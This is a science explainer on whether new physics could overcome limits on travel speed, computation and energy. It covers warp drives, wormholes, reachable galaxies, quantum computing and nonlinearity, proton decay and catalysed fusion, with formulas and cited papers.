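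Arrival times also can't reveal a change in light's speed that is the same at every energy, as *Lorentz-Violating Photon Decay into Neutrinos and Constraints from PeV Photon Stability* (2026) points out, but other observations can. *Probing Lorentz Invariance Violation at High-Energy Colliders* (2025) reports that the top speeds of electrons and photons differ by less than 5 parts in 10¹⁹. A ship that much faster than light would beat it to the nearest star by less than a ten-billionth of a second. The limits on neutrinos are weaker. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 arrived within hours of its light after about 168,000 years, so their speeds matched to a few parts in a billion.

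These results leave almost no room for faster travel by anything made of known particles. An undiscovered particle that barely interacts with them could still have a higher top speed, although nobody has evidence of one.

### Warp drives

General relativity suggests a way round the speed limit, because it restricts how fast things move through space but not how fast space itself can stretch. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble that carries a ship along while space contracts in front of it and expands behind. The bubble can have any speed v, yet the ship never overtakes a light ray beside it. The geometry is

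ds² = −c²dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²,

where f is 1 inside the bubble and falls to 0 outside. A ship that moves with the bubble has dx = v dt, so the second term vanishes and the ship's clock keeps pace with clocks on Earth.

Physicists can put this geometry into Einstein's equations to find what matter would produce it. *Black Holes, Warp Drives, and Energy Conditions* (2024) describes the resulting energy density as "manifestly negative". It is proportional to −v², so even a slow bubble needs negative energy in its wall. For a bubble of radius R with a thin wall of thickness d, the total is equivalent to a mass of about

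M ≈ −v²R²/(12Gd).

If the radius is 100 metres, the wall is 1 metre thick and the bubble moves at the speed of light, this comes to minus half the mass of the Sun.

Energy conditions are rules that exclude such matter. Under the weak energy condition, every observer measures an energy density of zero or more. The null energy condition is the corresponding rule for light rays. *Analyzing Warp Drive Spacetimes with Warp Factory* (2024) states that all known classical matter obeys these conditions. Quantum fields can break them, but only slightly in known cases. Quantum theory gives an energy density of about −4 × 10⁻⁴ joules per cubic metre between two metal plates a micrometre apart, and the plates contain vastly more positive energy.

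Jessica Santiago, Sebastian Schuster and Matt Visser proved that physically reasonable warp drives of the usual mathematical form break the weak energy condition. Their result for the null energy condition needs further assumptions, according to *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026). Several recent papers have described warp drives with positive energy. *Warp Drives and Martel-Poisson charts* (2024) explains that some designs appeared to avoid the problem because their designers calculated the energy density for only one special family of observers. Other observers would find that the same warp bubble breaks at least one of the conditions.

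Some designs fall outside the theorem, but each has a drawback. Greg Huey's moves faster than light and satisfies the weak energy condition, but it uses infinitely large membranes. Jared Fuchs and colleagues designed a shell of positive-energy matter, but it travels slower than light. *A warp drive with predominantly positive invariant energy density* (2025) presents a design whose energy is mostly positive but partly negative. *The Warp Drive* (2025) discusses filling the bubble with a fluid, but the fluid's pressure must outweigh a negative matter density to satisfy the null energy condition.

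Even unlimited negative energy would not allow a first trip faster than light. When a warp bubble moves faster than light, no signal from the ship can reach the bubble's front wall, so the crew can't create or steer the bubble from inside. Someone would first have to travel the route slower than light to put the required matter in place.

### Wormholes and averaged energy

A traversable wormhole, a tunnel between two distant places, also needs negative energy. Light rays converge as they enter the tunnel and must spread out as they leave. Ordinary matter only pulls them together, so something with negative energy has to push them apart.

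Since quantum fields can have negative energy in places, physicists ask whether the total along a light ray's whole path can be negative. The averaged null energy condition is that it can't:

∫ T dλ ≥ 0,

where T is the energy density as measured along the ray and λ marks the position on it. A traversable wormhole would need rays for which the total is negative.

In 2016, Thomas Faulkner and colleagues used the mathematics of quantum information to prove the condition for a broad class of quantum field theories in flat spacetime. Thomas Hartman and colleagues soon derived it from the assumption that signals cannot travel faster than light. Because this second proof assumes the speed limit, it can't serve as independent evidence for that limit.

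Nobody has a general proof of the condition for curved spacetime, which wormholes and warp drives would require, and the simplest version is false there. Many physicists expect a narrower version to hold, covering only light rays that take the fastest route between any two points on their path. This narrower version would rule out wormholes that act as shortcuts but allow others. In 2018, Juan Maldacena and colleagues described wormholes that quantum fields could hold open, but going through one would take longer than travelling outside it.

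The rule against shortcuts is therefore less secure than Lorentz invariance for known particles. If the rule failed, a civilisation could perhaps reach distant places sooner than light travelling by the ordinary route. Its physicists would then also have to explain what happens to messages sent to the past, since people at the two ends of a shortcut could repeat the exchange between Earth and the ship.

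### How many galaxies can anyone reach?

The speed of light limits how far anyone could ever travel because the expansion of space is accelerating. Measured in today's distances, a light ray that leaves now will eventually cover

D = c ∫ dt/s(t),

where s is the size of the universe relative to today and the integral runs from now into the infinite future. If s grows fast enough, the ray makes less and less progress each year and D is finite.

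Assuming that dark energy is constant, Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that something leaving today at the speed of light could reach only places that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. Under that assumption, distances between galaxy clusters will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they were already doing so, the limit would be 12/ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light-years. The actual limit is smaller because matter makes the present expansion somewhat faster.

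Ord calls the region within this distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. Astronomers can see the others only as they were long ago. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a picture of very distant galaxies, are already beyond this distance.

About three more galaxies pass out of reach each year, a tiny share of the total, so Ord sees little reason to hurry. A delay of a million years would put 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a billion years would put 20 per cent out of reach. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies of our own Local Group would remain within reach.

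Speed matters much more. Ships that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could go only a tenth as far and reach a thousandth as many galaxies, or about 20 million. They would also have to keep accelerating, because the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts. Explorers who had to report home could go only half as far as the limit, reaching about 2 billion galaxies even at light speed.

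### If dark energy changes

The assumption that dark energy is constant is less secure than the speed limit. The limit on reach depends on the long-term value of w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If dark energy with a constant w greater than −1 dominates the universe, s grows as t^(2/(3+3w)). The integral for D is finite only if that power is greater than 1, which requires w to be below −1/3.

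| Dark energy in the far future | What happens to the expansion | How far light could go |
|---|---|---|
| w stays below −1 | It tears apart galaxies and finally atoms | A finite distance, in a finite time |
| w = −1 (constant) | It becomes exponential | 16.5 billion light-years |
| w stays between −1 and −1/3 | It keeps accelerating, more slowly | A finite but greater distance |
| w stays above −1/3 | It stops accelerating | Any distance |
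| Its energy becomes negative | It reverses, and the universe collapses | As far as the remaining time allows |

The DESI galaxy survey's hints of weakening dark energy would affect which row applies, but they don't settle it. In the fit that *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) uses, w is about −0.7 today, would rise past −1/3 when the universe is 37 per cent larger than now, and would keep rising to large positive values. That rise comes from a simple formula that astronomers chose to describe the past, so it is a poor forecast.

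*Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) instead uses a physical model in which dark energy is the energy of a slowly changing field. Given the chosen data and starting assumptions, there is a 93.8 per cent probability that the field's lowest energy is negative, in which case the universe would eventually collapse. A different model could fit the same observations but predict a different ending. Weaker dark energy might therefore let a civilisation reach unlimited space, or it might lead to a collapse that limits the civilisation's time.

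Unlimited space would not guarantee unlimited resources either. Ord points out that most matter may decay before distant travellers reach it, and that other civilisations would probably claim part of the rest.

### Why quantum computers have limits

For some problems, a proposed answer is easy to check but hard to find. An example is deciding whether a van can visit every town on a list within a certain distance. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quickly checkable answers NP, and the hardest of them NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP, including breaking most codes and finding short mathematical proofs. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

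An ordinary computer that tries every possible n-bit answer to a problem may need 2ⁿ steps. A quantum search needs only about 2^(n/2). Theorists have proved that no quantum computer can do better by testing answers alone, without using any structure in the problem.

The proof depends on linearity. A quantum computer can test all 2ⁿ candidates at once by holding them in a superposition, but a single correct answer makes up only a tiny part of that state. Linearity prevents "one needle in an exponentially large haystack from shouting above the others" (Aaronson, 2005, *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*).

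### What a small nonlinearity would do

Abrams and Lloyd (1998), in *Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems*, showed how a computer could amplify the needle if quantum mechanics were slightly nonlinear. They used the version that Weinberg had proposed in the 1980s. Their first method has five steps:

1. Put n quantum bits, or qubits, into an equal superposition of all 2ⁿ candidates.
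2. Test all the candidates at once, and record the result in one extra qubit as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Reverse the first step and measure the n qubits. With a probability of at least 1/4, they all read 0. The extra qubit is then in a state proportional to (2ⁿ − S)|0⟩ + S|1⟩, where S is the number of correct answers.
4. Apply a nonlinear operation to the extra qubit repeatedly, to separate the state for S = 0 from the state for S = 1.
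5. Measure the extra qubit to find out whether a correct answer exists.

The fourth step is impossible in ordinary quantum mechanics. For n = 100, the two states differ by an angle of about 10⁻³⁰ radians. The state of a qubit corresponds to a point on a sphere, and linear operations only rotate the sphere, so the angle between two states never changes. In Weinberg's version, points at different latitudes rotate at different rates. This twists and stretches the sphere, and repeated stretching can make the angle grow exponentially.

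For n = 100, about 100 operations would be enough if each one doubled the angle. If each stretched it by only one part in 10¹², the computer would need about 7 × 10¹³ operations for n = 100 and twice as many for n = 200. Ordinary quantum search would go from about 10¹⁵ steps to 10³⁰ over the same range. Even a very weak nonlinearity could therefore make large problems much faster to solve.

But the same process magnifies errors, so an initial error of 10⁻³⁰ radians would look just like a correct answer. Abrams and Lloyd therefore proposed a second method, in which the computer pairs candidates that differ in one digit. If either candidate in a pair is correct, a nonlinear gate marks both. After the computer has done this for every digit, one correct answer is enough to mark all 2ⁿ candidates, and a single measurement detects the mark.

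Abrams and Lloyd considered this method robust against small errors, but Aaronson was not convinced. The gate has to work on states slightly different from the ones it was designed for, and it might magnify those differences. The standard methods of quantum error correction also fail in a nonlinear theory. The result holds for a perfect computer, but nobody has shown that it holds for every realistic one.

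### Linearity and the speed limit

Nonlinearity can also allow signals faster than light. *Quantum interpretations, causality and quantum computation* (2024) gives an example with two people, Alice and Bob, who share a pair of entangled qubits in the state

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

Alice's qubit comes first. If she does nothing, Bob's qubit behaves randomly in any measurement he makes. In Weinberg's theory, Alice could apply an operation that turns both 0 and 1 into 1. The pair would then be in the state

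(|10⟩ + |11⟩)/√2,

in which Bob's qubit is definitely in the superposition |0⟩ + |1⟩. Bob can choose a measurement that always gives the same result for that superposition but gives random results otherwise. With a few dozen pairs, he could tell almost at once what Alice had done, however far away she was.

*Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) cites a finding by Ning Bao, Adam Bouland and Stephen Jordan that, in the altered theories they studied, a ban on faster-than-light signals is equivalent to a ban on solving NP-hard problems quickly by brute force. The tests of relativity therefore give indirect support to linearity, but only within those theories.

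### Testing linearity

David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran have since constructed nonlinear theories that do not allow signals faster than light. In these theories, the electromagnetic field in one branch of a superposition can slightly affect another branch. The strength of the effect, ε, is zero in ordinary quantum mechanics.

Melnychuk, Giaccone and colleagues looked for such an effect with a radio transmitter in *An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2024). They measured qubits that were equally likely to give 0 or 1. A computer switched on the transmitter for each 1, and for each 0 it left the transmitter off and listened with a receiver cooled to about 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. If both outcomes exist as branches of one quantum state, a fraction ε²/4 of the transmitted power should leak into the branch where the transmitter is off. The team did not look at the individual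 results, in case their reactions made the branches diverge and weakened the effect.

They found no leak, which puts ε below about 1.15 × 10⁻¹². This limit is about 40 times tighter than the one from an earlier test of the same kind, described in *Experimental limit on non-linear state-dependent terms in quantum theory* (2022). *Test of Causal Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics by Ramsey Interferometry* (2022) reports a limit of 5.4 × 10⁻¹² from a different experiment in which a single calcium ion vibrated in two ways at once.

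These tests have two weaknesses. The radio test assumes that both outcomes still exist after a measurement. If the measurement destroys one of them, there is no second branch to send a signal. *Redshifting the Cosmological Constant in Unimodular Gravity via Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025) describes the other weakness. If our whole world is one small branch of a much larger superposition, anything a laboratory does hardly changes the total state. The nonlinearity could then be large and still produce nothing experimenters could detect. Engineers would find it equally hard to use, because they would have no more control over the total state than experimenters do.

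### Hardness as a law of physics

Aaronson proposed that physicists adopt the principle that no physical device can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. He compared it with the second law of thermodynamics and the ban on faster-than-light signals, which physicists use to reject proposed machines without studying every detail. Abrams and Lloyd had reasoned similarly when they took the extraordinary power a nonlinear computer would have as further evidence that quantum mechanics is exactly linear.

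Unlike the second law, the proposed principle could be refuted without any new physics. Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems are hard, so a clever method on an ordinary computer might solve them efficiently. Before 1994, someone might have proposed a similar law that factoring large numbers is hard, and it would have ruled out quantum computers as physicists now understand them. The principle is a reasonable guide to which theories deserve suspicion, but an experiment that clearly showed nonlinearity would outweigh it.

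Besides linearity, the limit depends on the premise that messages cannot be sent to the past. If they could, a computer could receive a candidate answer from its own future and check it. It would send the same answer back if it was correct and the next candidate if it was wrong. When a correct answer exists, history is consistent only if the computer receives a correct answer at the start.

Many theorists thought such time loops were powerful because they make quantum mechanics nonlinear. Shmueli (2024), in *Unitary Closed Timelike Curves can Solve all of NP*, found that a restricted, linear kind of loop could also solve every NP problem efficiently, given a widely believed assumption about which problems are hard. Shmueli (2026), in *What Can Be Computed with Indefinite Causal Structure?*, extended this result to quantum processes in which events have no definite order. Nobody knows whether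 these processes can occur in nature.

Altered laws can also reduce the steps a computation takes but increase the physical resources it needs. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Physics and computation*, studied a quantum computer with an operation that does not preserve total probability. It could solve NP problems in few steps, but in both physical designs they examined, the equipment or materials needed would grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

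### What gravity takes away

Quantum gravity seems to rule out some very powerful computers that older theories allow. One proposed machine would take one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter of a second for the one after that, and so on, finishing infinitely many steps in two seconds. Aaronson points out that within 150 steps, a single step would have to take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and most physicists doubt that times shorter than this have any meaning.

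Gravity also limits how much information an object can hold. Jacob Bekenstein imagined lowering an object slowly into a black hole. The black hole's entropy, a measure of hidden information, increases as it grows. If the object held too much information, its loss would outweigh this increase and total entropy would fall, breaking the second law. For an object of energy E and radius R, this reasoning gives a maximum number of bits:

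N ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2).

Under the Bekenstein bound, a one-kilogram object with a radius of 10 centimetres could hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The densest storage devices of roughly that size hold about 10¹⁵, so engineers are far from reaching the bound. Adding mass raises the bound until the object becomes a black hole and reaches the limit Hawking described, 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of surface.

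The Bekenstein bound rests on the second law of thermodynamics and on the entropy of black holes, which nobody has measured. In 2008 Horacio Casini proved a precisely defined version for quantum fields in flat spacetime without using black holes, so the basic idea has independent support. If the bound failed, a small device might store unlimited information, and computers that work with infinitely precise numbers would seem less implausible. If it holds, NP-complete problems could still be easy to solve, because the bound limits a machine's memory but doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm.

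### What gravity might add

Quantum gravity could also make computers more powerful. Many physicists believe that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate any physical process, a claim known as the quantum extended Church-Turing thesis. *Remarks on Black Hole Complexity Puzzle* (2020) notes that if gravity violates this thesis, people might use gravitational effects to outperform ordinary quantum computers.

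*Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality* (Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani, 2019) gives a reason to take seriously the possibility that quantum gravity allows computations that quantum computers cannot do efficiently. The paper studies a proposed equivalence between a universe with gravity and a quantum system without gravity on its boundary. In the universe with gravity, the inside of a wormhole keeps growing, and observers inside could in principle combine their experiences to measure its volume. In the boundary system, the matching quantity appears to be extremely hard to calculate. If it is, either translating between the two descriptions takes exponentially long, or quantum gravity violates the thesis that quantum computers can efficiently simulate any physical process.

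Susskind (2020), in *Horizons Protect Church-Turing*, offered a way to save the thesis. The observers have to enter a black hole to learn the answer and cannot send it back out, so an engineer outside would gain nothing from the calculation. Susskind acknowledged that some schemes based on quantum teleportation can retrieve information from behind a horizon, so this protection may not be complete. The equivalence also applies to universes where, unlike in ours, empty space has negative energy, and nobody has shown that gravity in our universe would give a computer any such advantage.

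## Could new physics lift the limits on energy?

The mass of a fuel sets the most energy that anyone can get from it, according to Einstein's formula

E = mc².

One kilogram of matter has a rest energy (mc²) of about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough to supply a gigawatt of power for almost three years. Burning a kilogram of petrol releases about one two-billionth of that.

Nuclear reactors also fall far short of this ceiling. A uranium-235 nucleus has a mass equivalent to about 219,000 million electronvolts (MeV), and splitting it releases about 200 MeV, or 0.1 per cent. Fusing deuterium with tritium releases 17.6 MeV out of about 4,690 MeV, or 0.4 per cent. Even fusing ordinary hydrogen into iron, whose nuclei are among the most tightly bound, would release only 0.9 per cent of the hydrogen's mass as energy.

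Nuclear reactions release so little of matter's energy because they rearrange protons and neutrons without destroying them. In ordinary matter, the baryon number is the number of protons plus the number of neutrons, and no experiment has detected a change in it. The proton is the lightest particle that carries baryon number, so it can decay only if baryon number can change.

Antimatter gets round the rule because an antiproton counts as minus one, so a proton and an antiproton can turn entirely into lighter particles and radiation when they meet. But nobody knows of any natural deposits of antimatter, and making it takes at least as much energy as it gives back, so it could only store energy, not supply it.

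### How long do protons last?

Many physicists, like Weinberg, expect the rule to fail eventually. Most grand unified theories, which merge the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces into one, allow protons to decay. In 1954, according to *Experimental Tests of Baryon and Lepton Number Conservation* (2026), Frederick Reines, Clyde Cowan and Maurice Goldhaber showed that protons last at least 10²² years on average. Super-Kamiokande, a huge water tank in Japan, has since raised this minimum to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years for decay into a positron and a pion (*Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0*, 2020). *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026) still gives that figure as the benchmark, and projects that a larger Japanese detector, which starts in 2028, and one already running in China will together reach about 10³⁵ years.

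If every proton and neutron in the Earth decayed at the fastest rate the present limit allows, the planet would release about 0.7 watts. Natural proton decay is therefore useless as a source of power, and engineers would need a way to speed it up.

### Three ways to destroy a proton

The Standard Model already contains a way to turn matter into radiation, through the weak force. The weak force's fields have many equivalent lowest-energy states, separated by energy barriers. When the fields pass from one state to the next, three baryons can turn into three antileptons, such as positrons. The arrangement of the fields at the top of the barrier is called a sphaleron, and *Impact of new physics on B+L violation at colliders* (2019) puts its energy at 9.1 × 10¹² eV. These processes conserve baryon number minus lepton number, which is zero for a hydrogen atom, with its one proton and one electron.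 Hydrogen could therefore in principle turn entirely into radiation.

In cold matter the fields would have to tunnel through the barrier, which reduces the rate by a factor of roughly 10¹⁶⁰. Moore explains in *The Sphaleron Rate* that the process becomes efficient at temperatures near 10¹¹ eV, or about 10¹⁵ degrees, some 70 million times hotter than the centre of the Sun. A cubic micrometre of space at that temperature would hold the mass-energy of 800 million tonnes of matter.

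The Large Hadron Collider's energy already exceeds the barrier, but a sphaleron resembles a coordinated bundle of many particles, which two colliding particles are unlikely to produce. Bezrukov, Levkov and colleagues (2003), in *Semiclassical Study of Baryon and Lepton Number Violation in High-Energy Electroweak Collisions*, calculated that the process stays exponentially rare up to at least 2.5 × 10¹⁴ eV. But Qiu and Tye (2023), in *Baryon number violating rate as a function of the proton-proton collision energy*, expect it to become 10,000 times more common between 1.3 × 10¹³ and 2.5 × 10¹³ eV. An experiment could settle this, but neither answer would lead to a power station. Destroying three baryons frees about 3 billion electronvolts (GeV), while each collision would need more than 9,000 GeV. To break even, an accelerator would have to waste less than about one part in 3,000 of the energy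 it uses, and any real accelerator wastes far more.

Another way to destroy protons requires magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole, north or south. Many grand unified theories predict them, but nobody has found one. The predicted monopoles have at least 10¹⁵ times the proton's mass and a tiny core in which quarks can turn into leptons. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan independently found that such a monopole could make a proton decay into a positron and short-lived particles. The monopole would be unchanged and could go on to destroy more protons.

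The rate was surprisingly high. A proton should almost never hit something as small as the monopole's core, yet *Magnetic monopoles* (2026) describes the monopole's effective target area as about the same as in ordinary strong-force collisions. *Bring Your Own Instanton* (2026) offers an explanation in which the quarks' presence rearranges the fields around the monopole, and this rearrangement converts the quarks without their reaching the core. Theorists have not yet resolved whether the calculated probabilities of all the outcomes add up to one, and *Proton stability in grand unified theories, in strings, and in branes* says the rate is hard to predict precisely.

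Carrigan (1985), in *Exotic Particle Catalysis*, estimated that one monopole might produce about a milliwatt. A trillion of them in a tank of water or liquid hydrogen a few metres wide would produce a gigawatt and destroy only about a third of a kilogram of matter a year. The operators would have to keep the monopoles from falling through the floor towards the centre of the Earth.

Making monopoles would be extremely difficult. A monopole with a mass of 10²⁵ eV contains 1.6 million joules, so one that produced a milliwatt would take 50 years to release as much energy as was used to make it, even if the process of making it were perfectly efficient. A collider would also need about a trillion times the Large Hadron Collider's energy to make one. Collecting natural monopoles looks no easier. The MACRO experiment in Italy found none, and its limit implies that no more than about four a year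 cross an area the size of a football pitch. *A new solar neutrino channel for grand-unification monopole searches* (2018) notes that some unified theories have monopoles that do not destroy protons, and others have no monopoles.

Black holes are the remaining possibility. Matter spiralling into a large one heats up and radiates between 6 and 42 per cent of its mass as energy, depending on how fast the hole spins. Astronomers see this happening in quasars, and it doesn't violate conservation of baryon number.

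A small black hole could turn nearly all the mass of the matter that falls into it into radiation. Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes radiate with a power proportional to 1/M², where M is their mass. A hole of 600 million tonnes would be about the size of a proton and give off roughly 10 gigawatts, partly as neutrinos that nobody could capture. It would be too cool to emit protons, so the protons and neutrons that fell in would come out as lighter particles. Its operators could replace the lost mass with any kind of matter, if they could push that matter into such a small target against the outgoing radiation. To get the hole, they would first have to squeeze 600 million tonnes into the volume of a proton or find a hole left over from the early universe.

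| Method | Share of mass released | Does it need new physics? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium fission | 0.1% | No | None, since reactors already use it |
| Deuterium-tritium fusion | 0.4% | No | Confining very hot fuel |
| Matter falling into a large black hole | 6 to 42% | No | The nearest known one is about 1,600 light-years away |
| Sphaleron processes | Nearly all | No | Temperatures of 10¹⁵ degrees |
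| Small black hole | Nearly all | Probably not, though nobody has observed Hawking's radiation from a black hole | Making or finding one |
| Monopoles | Most | Yes | Nobody has found one |

None of these methods would raise the limit of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram, but new physics could still transform energy technology. A monopole reactor would come much closer to the limit than a uranium reactor does.

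### Fusion with muons

A new particle could also make ordinary fusion much easier. Physicists have already tried this with the muon:

1. An accelerator produces negative muons, which enter a mixture of deuterium and tritium. Each muon takes the place of an electron.
2. Because a muon is 207 times heavier than an electron, it orbits about 200 times closer. It pulls a deuterium and a tritium nucleus to within about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ metres of each other, some 260 times closer than the nuclei in an ordinary hydrogen molecule.
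3. The nuclei fuse within about a trillionth of a second and release 17.6 MeV. The mixture doesn't need to be hot, and experimenters have seen this happen at 3 degrees above absolute zero.
4. The fusion usually frees the muon to start again. The cycle ends when the short-lived muon decays or sticks to the helium nucleus that the fusion has made.

Yin, Kou and Chen (2026), in *Muon-Catalyzed Nuclear Fusion*, give a formula for the number of fusions per muon:

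N = 1 / (λ_d/λ_c + ω),

where λ_d is the rate at which muons decay, λ_c is the rate of fusion cycles and ω is the probability of sticking in each cycle. With 4.55 × 10⁵ decays and 2 × 10⁸ cycles a second, the first term is 0.0023. The second is about 0.0045, so N is about 148. The experimental record is 150 ± 20, according to Kalow, Hinchen and colleagues (2026), in *The MuFusE Large-Volume Diamond Anvil Cell for Exploring Muon-Catalyzed Fusion*.

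At 17.6 MeV each, 150 fusions release 2.6 GeV. Both Yin and colleagues and *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) estimate that producing a muon takes about 5 GeV, so the process returns roughly half the energy it uses. Akhmedov (2021), in *Nuclear Fusion Catalyzed by Doubly Charged Scalars*, implies that producing a muon takes more than 8 GeV, which would lower that fraction.

If making a muon takes 5 GeV, breaking even takes 284 fusions per muon. But fusion produces heat and accelerators run on electricity, so a power station that turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity would need about 700 fusions per muon to power its own accelerator.

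Sticking is a bigger obstacle than the muon's short life. If muons never decayed, N would be 1/0.0045, or about 220, and each muon would return 3.9 GeV. If they decayed as usual but never stuck, N would be 440 and each would return 7.7 GeV. *The muon collider* points out that more intense beams would not help, because they would not change the energy balance for each muon.

No known law rules out a net gain. The muon's own mass accounts for only 0.106 GeV of the energy needed to make it, and sticking varies with conditions. In very dense fuel, experimenters have measured 10 to 50 per cent less sticking than theory predicts. Kalow and colleagues have built a cell that squeezes the fuel between diamonds to about 9,000 times atmospheric pressure, partly to find out why. Yin and colleagues estimate that lining up the spins of the muons and the fuel nuclei would raise N to about 193. Their model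 also gives values above 500, but those depend on several techniques that nobody has demonstrated.

### A catalyst that lasts

A stable particle would remove the problem of decay. Zweig (1978), in *Quark Catalysis of Exothermal Nuclear Reactions*, considered several heavy, negatively charged particles, including free quarks, which nobody has found. He recognized that such particles would still stick to the products of fusion, and suggested using slow neutrons to free those stuck to helium-3.

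A fusion catalyst with one negative charge stops working if it sticks to a helium nucleus, because the nucleus has two positive charges and the pair still repels other nuclei. *Stau-catalyzed d-t Nuclear Fusion* (Hamaguchi, Hatsuda and colleagues, 2012) calculates this effect for the stau, a particle predicted by supersymmetry. A stau would stick in only 0.15 per cent of fusions and would yield about 12 GeV before it was lost. But making one would take at least 10¹⁴ GeV, even on optimistic assumptions, so engineers would have to free each stau from helium and reuse it about 10¹³ times to break even.

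Such estimates can change a great deal. In 2006, Hamaguchi, Hatsuda and Yanagida calculated in *Stau-catalyzed Nuclear Fusion* that a stau in pure deuterium would return about 20 GeV. The detailed 2012 calculation cut that to 0.15 GeV.

Akhmedov found that a particle with two negative charges would do far better. It would cancel helium's charge completely, so the pair could still pick up another deuterium nucleus and continue. The catalyst would be lost only when it stuck to lithium-6, which has three positive charges. Akhmedov put the chance of this at about 3 in 10 billion per cycle, so each particle could catalyse about 3.5 billion cycles and release 7 × 10¹⁶ eV, or about a hundredth of a joule. Akhmedov acknowledges that some steps in the calculation are crude.

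Even this might not recover the energy used to make the particle in an accelerator. The particle would probably have a mass of at least 10¹² eV, and collisions would produce it so rarely that making one would take far more than a hundredth of a joule. Engineers would again have to recycle it, but this time recycling looks likely to take little energy. They could accelerate the stuck pairs into a target to knock the lithium off, using about a billionth of the energy that the freed particle would go on to release. The particle would have to survive for at least 30,000 years to release as much energy as it took to make.

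The alternative is to find particles left over from the early universe. Akhmedov estimated that extracting them from granite would be worthwhile, without recycling them, if the granite contained more than about 2 for every 10¹⁶ molecules. They would look like abnormally heavy atoms of familiar elements, and several searches have found none.

- In ordinary water, abnormal hydrogen makes up less than about one part in 10²⁸ for masses up to about 10¹² eV.
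- In seawater, the limit is 6 parts in 10¹⁵ for masses between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ eV.
- In the atmosphere, abnormal helium makes up less than one part in 10¹² to 10¹⁷, depending on the mass, up to 10¹³ eV.

The limits for heavy particles are less certain than they look, because such particles would sink towards the seabed and a sample from an ordinary depth might contain almost none. *Searching for heavy charged relics in the Earth* (Ebadi, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem and proposes spinning water in a centrifuge to look for particles heavier than about 10¹² eV. A month's work with one litre could test previously untested possibilities.

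Akhmedov and Pospelov (2024), in *BBN catalysis by doubly charged particles*, derived another limit from the first minutes after the big bang. Doubly charged particles would have attached to helium and helped it turn into lithium. Astronomers see so little lithium that there can have been at most one such long-lived particle for every billion hydrogen nuclei. If the early universe was hot enough to make these particles in the usual way, any that a collider could produce must have decayed within about 100 seconds, far too soon to be worth recycling. A longer-lived catalyst remains possible if the universe never became that hot, but it would then be very rare on Earth. *Long-lived doubly charged scalars in the left-right symmetric model* (2024), however, argues that searches still allow useful amounts if the mass exceeds 1.2 × 10¹² eV.

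Akhmedov's reactions would convert only 0.3 per cent of the deuterium's mass into energy, slightly less than deuterium-tritium fusion. The catalyst would be valuable because deuterium is plentiful in seawater and the reactor could run cold.

### Could energy conservation fail?

Raising the ceiling would require energy that comes from nowhere, or from something other than the fuel. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that energy is conserved if the laws of physics stay the same over time. In terms of the Lagrangian L, the formula that defines a theory,

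dE/dt = −∂L/∂t,

where the right-hand side is zero unless the formula itself changes with time.

If gravity were 1 per cent weaker every night, an engineer could lift a thousand tonnes of water 100 metres after dark, let it fall through a turbine by day, and gain about 10 million joules each time.

Physicists have looked for such changes and found none. Comparisons of atomic clocks show that the strength of electromagnetism changes by no more than a few parts in 10¹⁸ a year. Even a changing constant would probably not provide free energy, because in most theories with varying constants, a field causes the variation, and any energy an engineer gained would come from that field.

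Noether's argument doesn't give an expanding universe a fixed total energy, because space changes over time, and physicists have no generally accepted way to define the universe's total energy. Light left over from the big bang has lost more than 99.9 per cent of its energy as space stretched, and that energy has not gone anywhere else. Energy is still conserved within any small region over short times.

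A civilisation could in principle draw power from the expansion by tying a rope to a distant mass and letting the rope turn a generator as it unwound. If constant dark energy dominates, the energy from a mass m at distance r is at most

E = mc² (1 − √(1 − r²/R²)),

where R is about 17.3 billion light-years. At 10 million light-years, one kilogram would yield about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ joules, the same as a third of a tonne of petrol, even with a weightless and unbreakable rope. As r approaches R, the yield approaches mc² and never exceeds it, so even the expansion of the universe would not beat the ceiling.

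Dark energy is a poor source of power. A volume of space as large as the Earth contains about 6 × 10¹¹ joules of dark energy, roughly what burning 12 tonnes of petrol releases. Nobody could extract even that unless empty space had a lower-energy state to drop to.

### The second law

The second law of thermodynamics limits how much use anyone can make of the energy they have. Entropy never decreases overall, so heat at a single temperature can't keep an engine running. The law comes mostly from counting. Entropy is

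S = k ln W,

where k is a constant and W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. If 100 gas molecules move freely around a box, the chance of finding them all in the left half is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. A real gas has far more molecules, and the chance is correspondingly smaller.

This counting works for almost any kind of particle or force, so discovering new ones would not overturn it. The argument also depends on the universe having begun with extremely low entropy, for reasons nobody has established. That beginning explains why entropy was lower yesterday than today. Counting alone would suggest it was higher, because the known laws work almost equally well in both directions of time. Machines run on what remains of the early order, such as the temperature difference between the Sun and the space around it. New physics might reveal another store of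 order, as nuclear physics did, but using it would still increase total entropy.

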